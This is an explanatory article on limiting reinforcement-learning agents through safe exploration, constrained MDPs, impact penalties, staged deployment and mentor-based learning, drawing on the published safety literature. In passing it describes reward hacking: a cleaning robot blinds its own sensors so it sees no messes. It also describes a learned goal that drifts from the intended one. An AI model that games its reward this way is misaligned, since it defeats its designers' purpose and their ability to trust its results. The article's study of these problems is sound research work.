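# Safe exploration, impact penalties and staged deployment as limits on what an AI agent does

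## Reinforcement learning and three ways to limit an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions, observes the results, and receives a numerical reward. It learns to maximise its total reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, and to control robots. But the agent often finds out what an action does by taking it, so it can do harm while it learns. It gives weight only to outcomes that change its reward, so it can damage things that are not part of its task. Its designers can also release it into a setting that its training did not prepare it for. To address these dangers, researchers have proposed limits on what an agent may try, how much it may change, and where it may act.

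### How a cleaning robot learns

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example, and the same robot can illustrate reinforcement learning. At each moment the office is in some state, which includes the robot's position, which floors are dirty and whether the vase by the door is whole. The robot picks an action, which may be to move a step, mop or wait. The office then passes into a new state, partly by chance, since somebody may walk in with muddy shoes. The robot then receives a reward, say 10 points for each spill it removes and nothing otherwise. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

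A policy based only on the next reward would fail at this job, because the robot earns nothing for crossing an empty corridor but has to cross it to reach the spill at the far end. The remedy is to use the value of a state, the total reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes many learning algorithms as centred on estimating values accurately. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor, γ (gamma), shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a spill worth 10 points counts for 10 if the robot removes it on its next step, 9 if it needs two steps, and 8.1 if it needs three.

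The standard model of all this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the environment, and A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P gives the transition probabilities: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function: R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition.
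- γ, a number from 0 to 1, is the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever the agent did earlier. A policy π gives, for each state s, a probability π(a | s) of taking each action a. Its value from state s is

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps when the agent starts in s and follows π, and E stands for the average over chance. An optimal policy has the highest value that any policy can reach, from every state. R is simply whatever function the designer wrote down, and nothing in the mathematics ties it to what the designer wanted. The agent, for its part, usually starts without P.

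That is why learning needs exploration. A robot that finds one passable way of mopping and always repeats it will never find a better one, so it must sometimes take actions that do not look best on present evidence. Under epsilon-greedy, a simple method, the agent takes its best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Another method, R-max, treats unexplored actions as good until experience shows otherwise. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither method steers the agent away from danger. Suppose a robot with a wet mop stands beside a power socket and has four possible actions, one of which is to push the mop into the socket. If it acts at random on one step in ten, the probability that it takes that action on any given step is 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025. Over a hundred such steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent.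 An R-max agent would choose to push the mop into the socket because it had not tried that action yet.

### What each limit restricts

A designer can respond by looking for a perfect reward function or by limiting the agent's agency, which here means restricting its options, its effects or its reach. Limiting agency is less ambitious because the agent's goals do not need to be fully right. The robot's reward may still ignore vases, but the designer hopes it will do little harm anyway.

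Safe exploration restricts what the agent may try. A rule might limit the robot to actions from which it can recover. In a constrained MDP, the rule instead keeps the expected total of a separate cost signal below a set limit. Impact regularisation discourages the agent from changing the world by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the change, so a route past the vase can score better than a route through it.

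Staged deployment limits where the agent may act. The robot might work first in a simulated office, then in one empty room, and only later in the whole building during working hours. An agent's scope also includes its tools and permissions. Amodei and colleagues observe that a system that only makes recommendations to people has relatively limited potential for harm, whereas one that controls an industrial process can cause harm that people may be unable to correct.

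These limits apply in different places, which affects how much each one depends on the agent. A rule on exploration applies while the agent learns. An impact penalty is part of what the agent maximises, so the agent also searches for ways to keep the penalty low while giving up little reward. Restrictions on scope depend mostly on the people who decide what to connect the agent to.

### Why designers do not simply list what is forbidden

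A designer who worries that a robot will break a vase can subtract points for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it might cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

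In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task. Designers can anticipate most of what belongs in the task part because they build the agent for that task. The environment part is harder to specify because it has to cover everything else that could happen. The paper connects this difficulty with the frame problem, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged.

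Exploration raises the same problem. Engineers can program a learning helicopter to override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that such hard-coding works well when only a few things can go wrong and designers know them all in advance, but they doubt it would work for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues likewise call explicit lists of safety constraints labour-intensive and brittle. These are judgements about large, open-ended settings, not proofs, and in a narrow setting a short list may be the better choice.

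To rely on a general limit, we need some reason to think it will catch harms nobody listed. For impact penalties, the usual reason is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) builds on this idea with an example. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it to avoid breaking the vases on the way. When the robot starts, every vase in the room is intact. Few of the ways Alice could have acted before then would have left them all intact, so the robot can infer that she cared about them.

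Their method tries to fill in the missing part of the reward, so it is an alternative to limiting agency. An impact penalty uses the same observation more crudely, by assuming that the present arrangement is worth keeping. Lindner and colleagues call a penalty on large changes a coarse approximation of the environment part of the reward. That assumption is reasonable for an office but not for a building on fire.

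### The list of 2016

Safe exploration was already an established subject when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, and the paper described it as arguably the most studied of the problems it discussed. Side effects had received much less attention. The paper listed both among five research problems about accidents. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process, or make other implementation errors. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to move the discussion away from extreme scenarios about superintelligence and towards problems that researchers could already test by experiment.

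| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores the rest of the environment | It knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | It disables its own vision so that it finds no messes |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective costs too much to do often | It cannot ask people about every stray object before throwing it out |
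| Safe exploration | The agent tries actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It applies on a factory floor what it learned in an office |

Amodei and colleagues group the problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often. Safe exploration and distributional shift concern learning that goes wrong even though the objective is right.

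The paper does not list staged deployment as an entry. Staged deployment addresses distributional shift most directly, although the paper also recommends that agents do as much of their exploration as possible in simulation. The three limits mostly fail to prevent reward hacking. For example, a robot that blocks its own vision so that it cannot see dirt changes almost nothing in the office, so an impact penalty would hardly penalize it.

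### Harm from the reward and harm from learning

Lindner and colleagues separate side effects from failures of exploration by asking whether the harm would still occur if an oracle gave the agent an optimal policy for its reward. If it would, the reward is at fault; otherwise, the learning process is.

Suppose that a spill worth 10 points is three steps away if the robot goes through the vase and five steps away if it goes round, with γ = 0.9. The direct route is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 and the detour 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.56. The optimal policy therefore breaks the vase, and more training only makes the robot break it more reliably. Changing the reward can prevent this. If the vase breaks on the second step, a 2-point penalty is discounted to 1.8 and lowers the value of the direct route to 6.3, below that of the detour. But this penalty only protects the vase, which the designer happened to think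 of.

With the socket, by contrast, an optimal policy avoids the accident, because the robot receives no further reward if a short circuit destroys it. The accident happens only because the robot has not yet learned what the socket does. Raising the penalty would not prevent the first attempt, since the robot learns of the penalty by incurring it.

The test classifies an act by its cause, so the same act can be classified either way. Suppose the short circuit leaves the robot undamaged but ruins a freezer next door. The reward does not include damage to the freezer, so if using the socket offered any shortcut, the optimal policy would take it. If the socket made no difference to the reward, some optimal policies would use it and others would not. The definition does not settle that case, because the verdict would depend on which policy the oracle returned.

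Leike and colleagues built test worlds in which both kinds of harm occur. Each world is a grid of at most ten cells by ten, with a reward function and a separate performance function that measures what the designers actually want. The agent never observes the performance function. They call a problem a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are the same. They trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world.

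In the side-effects world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box stands in its way. If the agent takes the short path, it pushes the box into a position from which it cannot be moved back, while a longer path keeps the push reversible. The hidden function deducts 5 points for a box against a continuous wall and 10 for a box in a corner. Both algorithms learned to collect high reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back, as an optimal policy for that reward would.

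In the island world, a robot that is not waterproof has to reach a goal without touching the water, and at every step it also receives its distance from the water. Both algorithms eventually solved the task, but each entered the water more than 100 times along the way. Neither had a way to use the distance, so it had no effect. These failures did no lasting damage because the grid resets after every episode, but a physical robot would have broken the first time it entered the water.

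Another test world shows why "the learning process" covers more than exploration. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one cell. In the altered world, the average return was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. The reward did not cause the failure, since an optimal policy for the new grid would have crossed safely. The harm came from the move to a new setting after the agents had stopped learning, so a rule on exploration during training would not have applied. These were toy worlds and 2017 algorithms not designed for safety, so the results show that such failures occur but give little information about how often other agents would fail.

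Leike and colleagues argue that robustness problems tend to be self-correcting, because a more robust agent collects more reward and so has an incentive to overcome them. An agent has no such incentive to repair a faulty reward, which they take as a reason to give specification problems priority. The argument is sound for the finished policy, since a more capable agent comes closer to the optimum and loses the errors caused by poor learning, but not those caused by the reward. It is weaker for the learning period, because the agent has to make a mistake before it can correct it, and some mistakes make correction impossible. Amodei and colleagues add that sophisticated exploration could do more damage than random moves, since an agent that follows a bad plan coherently over many steps can get further with it.

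## What it means to explore safely

A rule against dangerous exploration needs an exact definition of danger, and researchers use several that permit quite different behaviour. A designer may limit the average amount of harm, limit the chance of any harm, forbid harm at every step, or require only that the agent can return to where it started. The designer must also decide whether the definition covers the finished policy or everything the agent does while it learns.

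### Two routes and four definitions

The most common definition comes from the constrained MDP. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, analysed a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, which minimises one cost while keeping the others within limits. In reinforcement learning, a cost function separate from the reward gives a number for the harm at each step. A policy is acceptable if

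E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ d,

where c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on are the costs at successive steps of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) and d is a limit that the designer picks. The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward among the acceptable ones.

Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip per episode. Route A earns a reward of 10 whether or not the robot crashes, and the probability of a crash is 0.2. Route B earns 6, and the robot never crashes on it. Each crash has a cost of 1, and the limit d on expected cost is 0.1. If the robot takes A on a fraction x of its trips, its expected reward is 10x + 6(1 − x) = 6 + 4x and its expected cost is 0.2x. The limit therefore requires x ≤ 0.5. The best policy picks A at random half the time and earns 8 on average. Under this policy, the robot meets the constraint exactly and still crashes about 100 times in 1,000 episodes.

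The coin toss does better than any fixed choice, because always taking A breaks the limit and always taking B gives up 2 per trip. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* contains a general result of this kind for long-run averages. With K cost constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. The robot has one constraint and randomises in only one state, the fork.

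Other definitions give other answers to the same problem.

| Definition | Exact condition | Best policy for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected total cost | E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d | With d = 0.1, A half the time: reward 8, about 100 crashes in 1,000 trips |
| Limit on the probability of any violation | Pr(the agent enters an unsafe state at some step) ≤ q | With q = 0.1 for each trip, the same |
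| No violation at any step | Pr(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 at every step t | With ξ = 0, always B: reward 6, no crashes |
| Recoverability | Pr(the agent gets home when someone recalls it) ≥ δ | With δ = 0.9, A half the time if a crash disables the robot; always A if it can still drive home |

### Average harm and the chance of harm

A limit on expected cost and a limit on probability are equivalent here only because a trip contains at most one crash and each crash has a cost of 1. The two limits differ when an episode can contain several violations. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden area in one episode out of 100 and stays there for 50 steps, each of which counts as a violation. The probability of a violation in an episode is 0.01, but the expected number of violations is 0.5.

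Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and show that a limit on the expected number of violations also limits the chance of any violation, but not the other way round. The chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is the expected number of violations. A designer who keeps the expected number below 0.01 therefore also keeps the chance of any violation below 0.01. However, this test is overly cautious and would reject the robot that strays once in 100 episodes. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent, and note that many requirements in robotics, such as a maximum chance of collision, are naturally expressed as probabilities.

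The guarantee also fails if the designer discounts costs the way reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards. With γ = 0.9, a crash 30 steps ahead counts for only 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, so a policy certain to crash then would satisfy a limit of 0.1.

A probability limit also needs a stated period. If the 0.1 limit applies to each trip, the delivery robot may take A half the time. If it applies to 1,000 trips together, the robot may take A only about once in 1,900 trips, and its average reward falls to just above 6.

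Some harms are most naturally limited by a total that must hold on every run, rather than by an average or a small probability. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. If the battery holds 60 units and the car needs 40 on half its trips and 80 on the rest, its average use is within the limit, but it runs flat on half its trips. Wachi and colleagues show how to apply such a limit to single steps: the agent tracks how much of the limit remains and never takes a step that would use more than that. After using 45 units, the car may not start a leg that needs more than 15. The agent still has to plan ahead, because a car with 15 units left that needs 20 to reach the charger has no permitted way to get there.

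A designer can also limit the average cost in the worst fraction of episodes. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) mentions this option among the variants of the constrained MDP. For the robot that takes A half the time, the worst tenth of episodes are all crashes, so the average cost there is 1, ten times the average over all episodes.

The strictest rule allows no violations, which makes this arithmetic unnecessary. Wachi and colleagues associate it with applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment, and note that stricter constraints usually lower the reward. The delivery robot loses 2 in reward per trip. The rule works in this example because B is perfectly safe. If B crashed once in a million trips, no policy would qualify, and the designer would again have to decide how much risk to accept.

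### Being able to return

A novice learning to fly a model helicopter at first keeps it low enough that it would land safely if the power were cut. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on this habit. The guarantees of most exploration algorithms hold only if the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. A crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own, so these guarantees do not apply to it.

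Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to remain able to return to its home state. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if there is a return policy that would bring the agent home with probability at least δ after someone recalls it at a random time T. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. They let the user set δ because almost every real system has some small chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks it.

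Simpler versions of this definition fail. A list of safe states and actions, for example, could not distinguish two policies that use the same states and actions a different number of times. Suppose a weak bridge holds with probability 0.9 at each crossing. A robot that makes one round trip gets home with probability 0.9² = 0.81, which meets a safety level of 0.8. If it makes two round trips, the probability falls to 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, which does not.

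The agent must also know enough to find a safe way home. If one of two doors leads home and the other into a pit, an agent that cannot tell them apart is in danger even though a safe route exists. A designer who averages the possibilities into one model can overstate the chance of getting back. Suppose a gate on the way back is either unlocked or locked for good, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push has an independent one-half chance of opening the gate, so ten pushes would open it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The true probability is 50 per cent however often the agent pushes.

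Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. They replace the safety condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly, but this rules out some safe policies.

They tested this on a simulated rover that explored a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck this way and learned little, reducing the uncertainty in its map by 3,214 units of entropy. With δ = 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and with δ = 0.70 it was 35,975. When they imposed the 0.98 limit on the averaged model instead, the rover did as badly as with no limit. This is a single simulated terrain, but it is a good counterexample to the idea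 that safety always reduces how much an agent learns.

Ray and colleagues accept recoverability as a rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a general definition, because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. What a robot is allowed to do depends heavily on what counts as home. If the cleaning robot's home state includes every detail of the office, the robot is not allowed to mop up a spill, because it cannot put the spill back. If home only means being at the charging dock, the robot can break every vase in the building and still comply. The rover avoids this problem because its state is little more than its position.

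Designers can combine the definitions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an agent that visits only states that very probably meet a safety threshold and that leave it a safe path onwards. The designer gives the agent a small set of safe states to start with, and the agent enlarges the set as it learns.

### Safety at the end and safety throughout

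A policy can satisfy any of these definitions after a training run that violated all of them. Suppose the delivery robot takes A on its first 1,000 trips, crashes 200 times, and then switches to B for good. Its final policy is safe, but the 200 crashes would still matter if it had trained on a public road rather than in a simulator.

According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms that limit cumulative cost usually aim for safety only once learning has settled, while those that guarantee safety during training typically use limits at each step. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that most constrained-MDP methods work with cumulative cost. In 2026, Mestres and colleagues still describe a limit on expected cumulative cost as a common approach, and they add that several well-known methods for it do not generally guarantee that the limit holds during learning.

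"Safe during training" can mean that each successive policy meets its limit on average, which is roughly what Mestres and colleagues prove for their method, with high probability and up to a margin of error. A delivery robot that started with B and slowly raised its share of A to one half would meet that standard throughout and would still crash. The phrase can also mean, more strictly, that the agent never violates a constraint. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concerns problems of this stricter kind, where constraints must hold with certainty even during training. A robot under such a rule cannot drive A to find out how often it leads to a crash, so it needs that knowledge from elsewhere. Impossibility results about traps make this difficulty precise.

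One way to avoid the problem is to train the agent only on existing data. Wachi and colleagues point out that this poses essentially no risk, because the agent never acts in the real environment while it learns. But it requires enough data, and people or machines had to act somewhere to collect that data.

When an agent learns by acting, Ray and colleagues recommend measuring its cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 trips on A and then 9,000 with the half-and-half policy. It crashes about 1,100 times, or 0.11 times per trip. If it continues to 100,000 trips, the rate falls to 0.101. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long run can make early harm hard to see in the average, but they prefer this measure because it counts every violation, not just those of the final policy.

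### Why use a separate cost at all

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that researchers adopt constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, and Achiam repeated the proposal in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They argued that safety requirements should be separate from the description of the task, and that constraints are a natural way to state them. They did not argue for a particular algorithm or for expected cost as the only kind of limit.

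The obvious alternative, a single reward with a fixed penalty for harm, is hard to set correctly. In the delivery robot example, if each crash carries a penalty of λ, route A is worth 10 − 0.2λ and route B is worth 6. The robot always takes A when the penalty is 19, crashing about 200 times in 1,000 trips, and never takes it when the penalty is 21. The switch comes at exactly 20, which the designer could not work out without knowing the crash rate and both rewards. If the reward for A were 12, the switch would come at 30. Ray and colleagues argue that, in general, a designer cannot convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training, and that too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything.

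A constraint lets the designer choose the outcome. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car can profit from reckless driving. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further reductions in harm bring no meaningful benefit. A constraint can set that point as a threshold, whereas a fixed penalty gives the agent a reason to keep giving up reward for ever smaller reductions in harm.

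The formalism is also popular partly because it is convenient. Wachi and colleagues note that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so existing methods carry over easily. That convenience is a fair reason to study the formalism but a weak reason to accept 100 crashes.

The main objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that somebody still has to specify the cost function. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that if errors in this function can produce an unsafe agent, the method may only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. An agent with a cost for collisions but none for damaging sockets will treat sockets just as it would under a reward function that ignored them.

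Ray and colleagues conjecture that a separate reward and cost function are easier to get right than one blended reward. They suggest that people can teach an agent a cost function from examples or preferences, just as they can teach it a reward, and that a cost may also carry over between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for teaching a robot to assemble another, but a cost for striking a human applies to both. The argument is persuasive for harms that designers have thought of, because an engineer can write down, dispute and check a requirement such as "at most one collision in 100,000 trips", which isn't true of a penalty of 20. It doesn't address harms that nobody listed.

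### Exploration by the algorithm and exploration by the policy

These definitions all concern what the agent does, but the source of its exploration also matters. In across-episode exploration, a human-designed algorithm determines what the agent tries over many training episodes. With epsilon-greedy, for example, the designer wrote the rule, can lower ε, and can switch it off when training ends.

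Within-episode exploration is part of the learned policy. If the cleaning robot trains in thousands of different offices, and each episode puts it in one of them at random, it will earn more reward by first looking behind a few doors to find out which kind of office it is in. Training reinforces this habit without anyone programming it, and the robot keeps it when it goes to work in a real building. OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 under randomised conditions, learned a similar habit of checking the health of a particular monster.

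Learned exploration is harder to control than random exploration, a point that came up in a debate among AI safety researchers about safe exploration and corrigibility (an agent's openness to correction by people). Random exploration is a separate component, so engineers can divide the safety problem into parts. If a robot's policy is safe without random moves, they then need to check only whether those moves are safe on average in that environment, and they can reduce the danger by ordinary means such as covering electrical sockets. This is a low standard, since an agent that is safe on average may still fall into a trap. When one learned policy both explores and does the task, there is no separate exploration rule to inspect or remove. If the robot has learned to explore by opening doors, engineers would have to retrain it to remove the habit.

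The two kinds of exploration also gather different information. A designer's algorithm can try actions whether or not they suit the agent's current goal, while a learned policy tends to look for information that helps with whatever goal it has learned. Suppose an agent trains in small mazes with a green arrow at every exit, and learns to seek green arrows when its designers wanted it to seek exits. In a larger maze where the arrow and the exit are in different places, skilful exploration will help it find the arrow sooner, but it has no reason to try the exit as well and see which one its designers prefer. Exploration makes this agent more competent without bringing its goal closer to the intended one.

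One answer is to train an agent to be uncertain about its goal, which would give it a reason to gather evidence about what people want. Developers would have to choose which goals the agent considers possible and verify that training had produced this uncertainty, and neither is easy.

A cost limit partly restrains within-episode exploration. During training, a violation counts towards the total whether a random move or a learned habit caused it, so the policy can learn to explore carefully. This works for harms that the cost function covers, in settings where the agent trained. Once learning stops, the cost signal no longer corrects the policy, and a robot in an unfamiliar building explores with the habits it already has. If the agent keeps learning after release, the boundary between episodes fades and the two kinds of exploration begin to merge. Researchers in the debate disagreed about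 whether "safe exploration" should cover both accidental mistakes and exploration in pursuit of a wrong goal, and one of them thought the two problems were almost unrelated.

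## Irreversible mistakes and the need for outside help

In some environments, even a highly skilled agent cannot know which actions are disastrous before it tries them. An example with two buttons proves this.

### The two-button argument

Suppose an agent faces two unmarked buttons. One gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The other leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 at every step whatever the agent does next. In world A the left button is the good one, and in world B the right button is. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of this kind, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The argument has three premises:

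1. Until the agent presses a button, it observes exactly the same things in both worlds.
2. Its choice depends only on what it has observed and on chance, so it presses the left button with the same probability p in both worlds.
3. The first press is final.

Over T steps, the agent's expected total reward is pT in world A and (1 − p)T in world B. An agent that knew which world it was in would earn T. The shortfall, called regret, is (1 − p)T in A and pT in B. The two regrets add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. An agent that tosses a coin loses half the available reward on average in each world, while one that always presses left earns the full reward in A and nothing in B.

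Learning theorists usually ask for regret that grows more slowly than T ("sublinear" regret), so that the average loss per step falls towards zero. No learner can achieve this in both worlds. Adding a third button for waiting would not help if it gave no reward or information, because an agent that waited forever would have regret T in either world.

The argument applies to agents of any intelligence, because no amount of computation can distinguish identical observations. A very capable agent can avoid the conclusion only if one of the premises is false. The first premise is often false, because real buttons have labels and real agents know some physics.

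### How standard theory leaves out traps

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume an ergodic environment, and the two-button world is not one, because nothing leads out of the trap.

The assumption also takes less obvious forms, such as dividing learning into episodes and resetting the agent after each, or measuring regret from the agent's current state. An agent in the trap earns 0, but so would the best possible policy from there, so the agent has zero regret from that point on and counts as optimal. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees of this kind for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

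These assumptions are unsafe for a spacecraft or a surgical robot if its simulator leaves out something important about the real world.

### The fate of an agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result. It covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones that never return to an earlier state. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position, with probability 1. This is a weak demand, since an agent in a trap can still meet it.

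The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Under it, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

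The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it tries one n times and then gives it up for good. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in it the next attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must approach the optimum in every environment therefore has to try again. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so, as with the wet mop and the socket, enough attempts make the accident almost certain.

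One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he did not test it, which an asymptotically optimal agent would have done.

The theorem concerns what happens eventually and does not specify when. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases, such as a chess program that cannot destroy itself but has lost nothing. Most importantly, the result does not apply to agents that settle for less than optimality. Cohen and colleagues give the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward according to its beliefs about all computable environments, and which may at some point stop exploring.

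A simplified version of their example shows why. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50 per cent belief that it will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 per cent confident that the action will never give a reward. One more attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up. It may miss a large reward, but it also stops taking the risk. Such an agent is still not safe, because an early experiment that looked worthwhile could have led into a trap.

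### Prior knowledge and caution

The simplest solution is to give the agent knowledge in advance. Designers can tell it exactly which actions are forbidden, or start it with a policy or a set of states that they have certified as safe. Kosoy argues that this is a modest requirement for any task people can already do, because the knowledge exists. Transferring it to a machine is difficult because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down.

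An agent can also infer dangers it has never encountered. Chemists avoid some substances that no human has ever been exposed to, because they understand similar ones. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) suggests that an agent with a good model of its world could do the same after exploring only the safe parts.

Without such knowledge, the agent can be pessimistic and avoid whatever it does not understand, but only if it has a safe alternative. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that in each round either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy that worked in training. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a fully familiar one, and they assume that the reward cannot change by more than L per unit of distance.

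That assumption makes learning possible. Suppose the policy earns 0.5 in the familiar situation and L is 0.1. At a distance of 4, the worst possible reward is 0.1, so the agent can act and learn, but at a distance of 1,000 it is −99.5. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region, and only where its evidence does not already show that acting is harmful. Its regret is sublinear if the situations come independently from a fixed distribution.

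They also prove that caution is necessary but not always sufficient. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent faces the two-button problem again. It cannot find out whether acting is good without risking an enormous loss, and if it always abstains, it may miss a reward of 1 in every round. The method also requires abstaining to be harmless, which it is for a robot that can stand still but may not be for a car on a motorway.

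Some evidence suggests that caution helps in practice. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports an experiment in which 12 language models acted as agents on 144 simulated tasks. Detailed instructions to quit when a task looked risky raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.03. The experiment did not test a general reminder to be safe, so the option to quit may not account for all of the improvement. A further limitation is that another language model assigned the scores.

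### Asking a mentor

An advisor who already knows which button is good can solve this problem. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act at each step or let the advisor act and watch. In the two-button world, the agent delegates once and sees the advisor press left. Since the advisor never enters traps, the agent can rule out world B and needs no further help.

The general algorithm works the same way, using a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief in each, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a stretch of time. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If so, the action cannot lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the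 advisor.

Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that enters a trap and has at least a small probability of taking the best action. An advisor who chose at random among safe actions would qualify, so the agent can end up doing much better than its advisor. The guarantee bounds both the agent's total regret and the number of times it delegates to the advisor. If the agent's planning horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on regret grows about 1,000-fold and the bound on delegations about tenfold. The guarantee also requires that the true environment be among the agent's hypotheses and that the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions be finite.

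Cohen and colleagues drop the finite list. Their agent, Mentee, defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested an approximate version on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a permanent trap, with a mentor who knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 per cent of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe only because the mentor does it, and when Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise badly and destroy itself.
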